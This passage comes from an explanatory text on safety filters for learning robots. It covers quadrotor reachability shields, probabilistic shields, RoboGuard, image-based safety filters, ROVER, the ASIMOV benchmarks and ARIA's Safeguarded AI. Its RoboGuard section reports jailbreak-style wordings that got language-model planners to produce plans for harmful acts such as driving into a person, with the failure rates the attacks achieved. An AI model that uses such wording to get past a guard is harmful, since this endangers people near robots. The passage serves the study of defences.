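Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, applied this kind of learning to a real quadrotor. They used Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which is like the shield's game played in continuous time. The controller tries to keep the quadrotor between floor and ceiling while an opponent chooses the worst disturbance within some bound. The solution gives a safe region of heights and vertical speeds, and the best command at each point. The agent can do anything inside the region, but the computed command takes over at the boundary.

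The size of the region depends on the disturbance bound. Suppose a quadrotor at full thrust can slow its descent at 5 m/s², but unexplained forces might reduce that deceleration by up to 1.5 m/s². If it is descending at 2 m/s, it then needs 2²/(2 × 3.5) = 0.57 m to stop. If measurements show that the forces reduce the deceleration by at most 0.5 m/s², it needs only 0.44 m and may fly lower.

In their first experiment, Fisac and colleagues kept a fixed bound of 1.5 m/s² and started the agent with every setting at zero. The quadrotor had to alternate between heights of 1.5 m and 0.1 m. The untrained agent commanded no thrust, so the aircraft fell until the safety controller applied full power just above the floor. For a while, control switched rapidly between the agent and the safety controller. After about 40 seconds the agent managed to climb, and after 60 it was roughly following the planned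 heights, without the aircraft ever having crashed.

The safety controller also slowed the learning, because the agent received no information about how its own commands would have worked while the controller was flying. An agent that keeps reaching the boundary spends much of its time with the controller flying.

In the second experiment, the quadrotor learned the disturbance too. It compared its measured acceleration with the model's prediction and fed the differences into a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function and how uncertain the estimate is at each point. The new bound at each height and speed was the range that contained the disturbance with 95% probability.

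After ten seconds of flight, the quadrotor calculated a new region from this bound, but the region was too large because the quadrotor had too little data to estimate the disturbance well. Fisac and colleagues had included a second check for this case, which uses the latest measurements to calculate the probability that the disturbance at the current point lies within the bound. Suppose the bound was 0 ± 0.5 m/s² with 95% confidence, and new measurements move the estimate to 0.4 m/s² with the same uncertainty. The confidence that the disturbance lies within the original bound falls to about 65%. If the engineers have set a threshold of 80%, the safety controller takes over even though the aircraft is well inside its region.

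That happened several times in the experiment. The safety controller kept the quadrotor from following the planned path down to the floor until the region had been recalculated from 20 seconds of data. The new region was smaller than the second but larger than the original. The quadrotor then resumed the full path and needed no further interventions of this kind.

The 95% applies to each point separately, so it is not the probability that a whole flight is safe. Fisac and colleagues also describe a check on the whole region, but the calculation was practical for only about 25 sample points, so they used the simpler local check in flight. Their example has only two changing quantities, height and vertical speed, because the computation required rises steeply with each one added. Other software kept the aircraft level.

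### A wrong model and a cautious one

Designers can easily choose a bound that is too small or too large. Fisac and colleagues explain that the proof doesn't apply to the real robot if the bound is too small, and that the agent has little room to learn if it is too large.

In the parcel corridor, suppose the forklift can sometimes move two squares in a turn, but the shield assumes it moves only one. With the robot in square 2 and the forklift in square 4, the shield lets the robot stay, and the forklift hits it when it moves two squares. If the engineers allow for two squares from the start, the shield never lets the robot into square 1 while the forklift is in the corridor, because the forklift could always trap it there. The robot is then safe but collects no parcels, and more practice won't help because the shield blocks it whatever policy it learns.

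The robot facing the wall can fail in the same two ways. A bound of 0.5 m/s on the push keeps it a metre from the wall. If it starts 2 m away, wrongly estimates that the push is at most 0.1 m/s when it is really 0.5 m/s, and always uses the full speed permitted, it hits the wall after about 2.5 seconds.

In the third quadrotor experiment, Fisac and colleagues deliberately used a wrong bound on disturbances. They allowed for up to 2 m/s², which was ample for normal flight, and then switched on a fan near the floor. Without the confidence check, the quadrotor struck the ground repeatedly. With it, the quadrotor detected the mismatch as it descended, climbed away and avoided the affected space for the rest of the flight.

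This is strong evidence that monitoring the model can prevent some accidents that a fixed bound would allow. Monitoring worked partly because the fan's effect grew gradually towards the floor, so the first signs appeared while the aircraft still had room to climb, a warning that the ground robot on the wet floor did not have.

Learning a better bound is therefore most useful when the robot can measure the unknown quantity safely, for example by testing its brakes in an empty hall or watching the forklift from the bay. But seeing the forklift move slowly a hundred times does not prove that it never moves faster, and calm air at one metre is weak evidence about the air at ten centimetres. The proof still has to include an assumption about how far the measurements apply to other conditions. Platzer accepts that no analysis can make the system safe if every assumption in the model is wrong.

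### Accepting a stated risk

Engineers can also make a shield less strict by allowing a small probability of harm. Suppose the forklift has a 0.1 probability of moving towards the robot each turn. When the forklift is in square 4, the ordinary shield keeps the robot out of square 1. If the robot went in and waited, the quickest collision would take three approaches in a row, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. A probabilistic shield compares the chance of a violation with a limit the engineers choose, so it might let the robot in. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) studies such shields. An MDP is a Markov decision process, the kind of model used to calculate the ACAS X table.

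In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer object to ignoring unlikely disturbances, because even one with a 5% probability may occur during a long drive. Small risks also accumulate in the corridor, where the quickest collision alone has a 63% chance of happening at least once over 1,000 visits to square 1. The risk allowed for each action must therefore be far smaller than the risk engineers would accept over the robot's working life.

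An engineer also needs a source for the probabilities in the shield's model. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the case where the model is learned. Early in training, the model is based on few observations. If the forklift has not approached in 100 turns, an engineer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the probability of it approaching is below about 3% per turn.

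*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) bases an adaptive shield on proofs that leave some quantities as parameters. The ground robot's proof did this too, since it held for any braking power b. A robot that learns more about its brakes can put a new bound into the same formula without a new proof, but the guarantee depends on that bound being correct.

All these filters also need the robot's current state as input. The *Seaquest* agent worked from the screen image, but its shield read the oxygen level, the depth and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. The quadrotor's position came from a laboratory motion-capture system. A robot in a home kitchen has to rely mainly on its cameras. Recent work such as *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) tries to build the model that the filter uses from images as well.

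## Robots directed by language models

The robots in the last section learned how to behave, but engineers had fixed their tasks and prohibitions beforehand. A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language may be asked to do anything. If someone tells it to fetch a knife, it should bring one to a cook but not to a toddler. Engineers can write the rule "do not harm anyone" in advance, but they cannot list everything it forbids in every room the robot will enter.

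### A written plan or a direct motion

Engineers use large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, to direct robots in two main ways. In the first, they give the model a list of functions the robot can perform, such as `goto(kitchen)` or `inspect(shelf)`. The model turns a request into a sequence of these functions, and conventional software does the driving and mapping.

The second design, a vision-language-action model, needs no such list. A neural network receives the camera images and the instruction, and outputs the robot's motion directly. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models include one of this kind.

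A written plan is easier to verify than the output of a vision-language-action model, because a program can read the plan before the robot moves. A vision-language-action model produces a stream of small movements, and no single movement corresponds to an event such as entering the store room or spilling the coffee.

### Translating a rule into a formula

A computer can check a plan against a rule only if the rule is written as a formula. People translated the rules of the air and parts of traffic law by hand, but even a short rule can be mistranslated. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must never visit the conference room while the room is busy. The rule is written □(busy ⇒ ¬conference), where □ means "always".

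Their survey prints the formula without the brackets. By the usual convention, □ then applies only to "busy", and the formula means that if the room is always busy, the robot is not in it at the start. A robot that starts outside the room satisfies this version even if it later interrupts meetings.

In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) use a language model to do the translation while the robot is working. Their system, RoboGuard, starts with a few general rules and a description of the robot's functions. In their tests, the rules were to respect privacy, avoid physically harming anyone and stay out of potentially hazardous areas.

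The robot maintains a map that lists the regions it can drive through, the objects it has seen and the region from which it can reach each object. RoboGuard's language model uses this map to turn the rules, one at a time, into constraints for the current scene. The model never receives the user's request, so a user cannot word a request to make it ignore a rule.

Suppose the map contains a corridor, a kitchen and a store room with a chemical spill. From the rule about hazardous areas, the model should derive

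□¬goto(store room)

The constraint may contain only the robot's own functions, applied to things on the map, so a program can compare it directly with a plan made of the same functions.

### Checking the plan

RoboGuard converts the constraints into an automaton, a diagram of states and arrows like the rovers' plans. The store-room constraint needs only two states, "obeyed" and "broken". Going to the store room moves the automaton from "obeyed" to "broken", and no arrow leads back.

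Suppose the planner proposes `goto(corridor)`, `goto(store room)` and then `inspect(shelf)`. The first step leaves the automaton in "obeyed", but the second moves it to "broken", so RoboGuard rejects the plan. If the plan had led to the kitchen instead, RoboGuard would have passed it unchanged.

Ravichandran and colleagues describe this stage as changing an unsafe plan to obey the constraints while keeping as much of the original as possible. The algorithm they print is simpler. It returns the plan if it passes and otherwise returns only the constraints, which a robot could satisfy in this example by staying where it is.

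They prove that the result of this stage satisfies the constraints, whatever the planner proposed. The proof does not cover the earlier stage, in which a language model interprets the general rules for a particular room. If that model misses the spill, it writes no constraint about the store room, and the verified stage approves a plan to drive in because the plan violates none of the constraints it was given.

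### How often the interpretation failed

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with seven kinds of harmful request, including blocking an emergency exit and colliding with a person. They worded each request in ten ways and tried each wording on three kinds of simulated map, for 210 trials per method. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the plans, and a separate copy wrote the constraints. The planner already refused nearly all the harmful requests when they were plainly worded, so the researchers also tested instructions designed to get past its refusals.

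| Test | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks completed | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful plans: plain wording | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmful plans: fixed misleading template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Harmful plans: wording optimised against the unguarded robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Harmful plans: wording optimised against the guarded robot | Not applicable | 2.5% to 5.2% |

The 5.2% came from attacks in which the attacker could see both the map and RoboGuard's constraints. The rate "below 3%" in the paper's summary holds only for attacks in which the attacker had less information.

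The plan check enforces whatever constraints it receives, so the researchers attribute the remaining failures to missing or unsuitable constraints. In some trials, for instance, the model had to identify a hammer as a possible weapon as well as a tool.

Another experiment shows how much depends on this unproved stage. In the office-building maps, harmful plans got through in 4.3% of trials. The rate rose to 12.8% when the researchers stopped the model from reasoning step by step before it wrote the constraints, and to 25.7% when they also made its output more random. The theorem about the plan check applied equally to all three versions.

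RoboGuard also ran on a Jackal, a small wheeled robot. When the researchers used optimised wording, all 35 harmful requests succeeded without RoboGuard and none succeeded with it. With only 35 attempts, however, a true failure rate of up to about 8% is still plausible. In one trial, the researchers told the robot to find a person and drive into them. RoboGuard let it explore while the map contained no people. Once the robot found someone, RoboGuard added a constraint and blocked the collision.

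That depends on the robot detecting the person. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate map, and that its logic may not suit cases where the physics of the motion matters. Like "move" in RoboChart, `goto(corridor)` is only a name, so a robot with RoboGuard would still need something like the ground robot's monitor to control its speed and braking.

### Filters for things that are hard to measure

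A robot arm that carries a mug of coffee must not spill it. To write this prohibition as the ground robot's was written, engineers would need equations for the liquid, the shape of the mug and the grip, along with a way to measure how full the mug is. Some researchers instead have the robot learn a model from camera images and build a safety filter inside it:

1. One network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, z.
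2. A second network learns from recordings to predict the list f(z, a) that will follow if the robot takes action a.
3. People mark the images that show spilled coffee. A third network learns from them to give each z a score ℓ(z), which is negative after a spill and positive otherwise.
4. Software calculates V(z), the lowest score the robot will reach from z if it always takes the best available action.

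In symbols,

V(z) = min(ℓ(z), maxₐ V(f(z, a)))

The filter passes an action only if it leads to a positive V. In an invented example with four situations:

| Mug | Score now, ℓ | Best next situation | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 3 | Level | 3 |
| Tilted | 2 | Level | 2 |
| Tipping over | 1 | Spilled | −2 |
| Spilled | −2 | Spilled | −2 |

A mug that is tipping over has not spilled yet, so its current score is still positive, but V is negative because every action leads to a spill. The filter therefore lets the arm tilt the mug but stops the arm before the mug begins to tip over. The situations with a positive V correspond to the fighter's recoverable set.

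With this method, people can forbid anything they can recognise in a picture, such as spilling, tearing or crushing, without writing equations. However, the guarantee covers only the learned model's predictions. If the recordings contained only half-full mugs, the second network may predict that a full one can tilt just as far without spilling, and the filter will allow the spill. If the mug has a lid, the image may not show how full it is. For realistic images, another network usually has to estimate V, so the filter may make mistakes even when the learned model is accurate.

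Engineers can measure the errors on new recordings and require V to exceed some margin. That makes spills less likely in conditions like those recorded, but it does not bound the error in an unfamiliar kitchen. Network verifiers are not yet much use on large image networks.

### Testing a policy without looking inside

A regulator may not even have access to the network. *ROVER*, by Sakano, An and colleagues (2025), is a method for judging such a robot by its recorded behaviour. A regulator writes rules in signal temporal logic, which adds measured quantities and time limits to the logic used above. One of their rules for a small wheeled robot is

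□(distance < 0.5 m ⇒ ◇[0,50] distance ≥ 0.5 m)

Whenever the robot comes within half a metre of an obstacle, it must be at least that far away again within 50 time steps. On its own, this rule would let the robot bump into the obstacle and back off, so a regulator would also need a rule against touching it.

Each run receives a score for the margin by which the robot obeyed or broke a rule. For a speed limit of 90 km/h, the score is 90 minus the robot's highest speed, so a run that reaches 102 km/h scores −12. The regulator reports the average and worst scores to the designers, who adjust the rewards and retrain the robot.

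Sakano and colleagues tried this on two policies trained by reinforcement learning, one for the video game *Super Mario Kart* and one for a simulated TurtleBot3, the wheeled robot:

| Rule | Runs that obeyed it before retraining | After |
|---|---|---|
| Game: stay below 90 km/h | 30% | 83% |
| Game: return to the track within 60 steps | 8% | 99% |
| Game: don't accelerate out of a sharp turn too soon | 87% | 95% |
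| Robot: don't keep turning sharply | 9% | 36% |
| Robot: reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% | 54% |
| Robot: don't linger near an obstacle | 45% | 67% |

The reported average gain is 43.8 percentage points. That average appears to include a gain of 53 points on sharp turns, but the paper's results show a gain of 27. With 27, the average is 39.5, which is still a large improvement.

The worst scores improved less than the averages, which the pass rate alone does not show. After retraining, only 1% of runs in the game still broke the rule about staying on the track, but the worst score was still −19.

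*ROVER* works without knowledge of the network, so regulators could in principle apply it to a vision-language-action model. The study did not test one. *ROVER* does not prove that a robot will never do something prohibited, because the recorded runs might not include the situations in which it fails. Sakano and colleagues leave the search for rare failures to other methods.

### What the ASIMOV benchmarks measure

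A robot's software has to recognise a danger before the robot can avoid it. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks, named after Isaac Asimov, whose First Law inspired Weld and Etzioni, test whether models can recognise dangers. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version, which consists of questions about images and written scenarios. Some of the scenarios come from real injury reports.

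The score is the proportion of answers in which the model's judgement of "safe" or "unsafe" matches people's. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that the general-purpose Gemini 2.0 Flash and the robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER performed about equally well on the images and the injury reports. Google DeepMind had trained the robotics model on questions of this kind, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would judge unfamiliar dangers.

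An updated version, ASIMOV-2.0, appeared with *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025). It covers more of the rare ways people get hurt and adds generated videos and tasks involving physical constraints. Its injury questions are about whether there is a risk, how severe it is, and what an action would lead to.

Researchers also use the first benchmark to improve "constitutions", lists of rules in ordinary language that they give to a model. Software proposes amendments to make the model agree with people more. A constitution resembles RoboGuard's general rules, but the model both interprets and applies the rules, so no stage has a proof.

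These benchmarks measure knowledge, which a robot needs but which does not guarantee safe behaviour. A model could correctly answer that a pan handle should not stick out over the edge of a stove, and the robot could still leave one sticking out because its arm was slightly off target. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes Google DeepMind's layered approach, in which the model reasons about safety before it acts and separate low-level systems handle physical dangers such as collisions.

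### A gatekeeper for general AI systems

RoboGuard's proof covers a plan but not the meaning of the rules or the accuracy of the map. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposes a more ambitious approach that would bring both within a mathematical model that people can inspect. It was written for a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Proposals of this kind are known as guaranteed safe AI.

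Dalrymple argues that tests of an AI system cover only a finite number of situations, while its users can put it into endlessly many others. He proposes that a "gatekeeper" should allow a system to act only within limits that someone has proved safe. It would need:

- **A world model**, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the relevant part of the world.
- **A specification**, which defines harm in terms of that model and limits its probability.
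- **A proof and a proof checker.** The proof shows that the system meets the specification in the model, and the checker confirms each step.

The specification for a household robot might be that using it raises the chance of an injury in any hour by no more than one in a million, compared with leaving it switched off. The world model would have to cover the robot, the people, the furniture and anything else that could contribute to an injury.

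AI systems would help to write the model and search for the proof. Nobody would have to trust them to get the proof right, because a proof is much easier to check than to find. Finding the ground robot's invariant took some thought, for example, but a theorem prover could check the three obligations once someone had proposed the invariant. A proof checker can also be a small program that engineers verify separately.

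### What became of the programme

ARIA had set aside £18 million for an organisation to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed, but Dalrymple later cancelled this part of the plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The money went to tools for writing models and checking proofs.

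ARIA had also funded nine teams to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). These teams may finish their projects, but ARIA dropped the planned next phase, which would have applied the method to systems that combine software with physical processes.

In a revised *Safeguarded AI* plan from May 2026, Ammann also says that international agreement to use gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. As of late 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, sharing £22 million, to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. This continues the work of HACMS, the programme behind the unmanned helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who used to lead HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. *Safeguarded AI* is due to end in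 2027.

### Whether anyone can write the model

Critics object that nobody has an adequate world model or specification for a general-purpose machine. A proof about a household robot would be worthless if the model left out that children climb on furniture, or if the definition of "injury" did not include an allergic reaction to food the robot served. The lift's definition of "moving" had the same problem, but there is far less to leave out when modelling a lift.

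Dalrymple anticipates this objection and agrees that engineers cannot write down the whole complexity of the world by hand. He proposes building a language in which AI systems and human experts can develop models together, one application at a time. The models could allow a range of probabilities or a family of starting conditions instead of exact values, as the ground robot's model allowed any obstacle speed up to a limit. People would audit each model before anyone relied on it. His early examples, such as balancing an electricity grid, come from areas where engineers already have good models.

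This answer is reasonable for an electricity grid, but for a robot in a home it leaves the hardest work to the auditors, who would have to notice what is missing from a very large model written partly by AI. Ammann recognises this difficulty. She writes that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust depends on the specifications and assumptions, so people will need tools that point out hidden assumptions and unusual cases. She also proposes monitors that compare the model with what happens in operation, although these may detect a mismatch too late, as the ground robot's monitor did.

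ARIA's cybersecurity projects are unlikely to settle the question. Manufacturers have specified in detail how the processors that run programs behave, but nobody has written such a specification for a kitchen where a robot might work. Ammann's plan lists robots in human environments only as a possible application.
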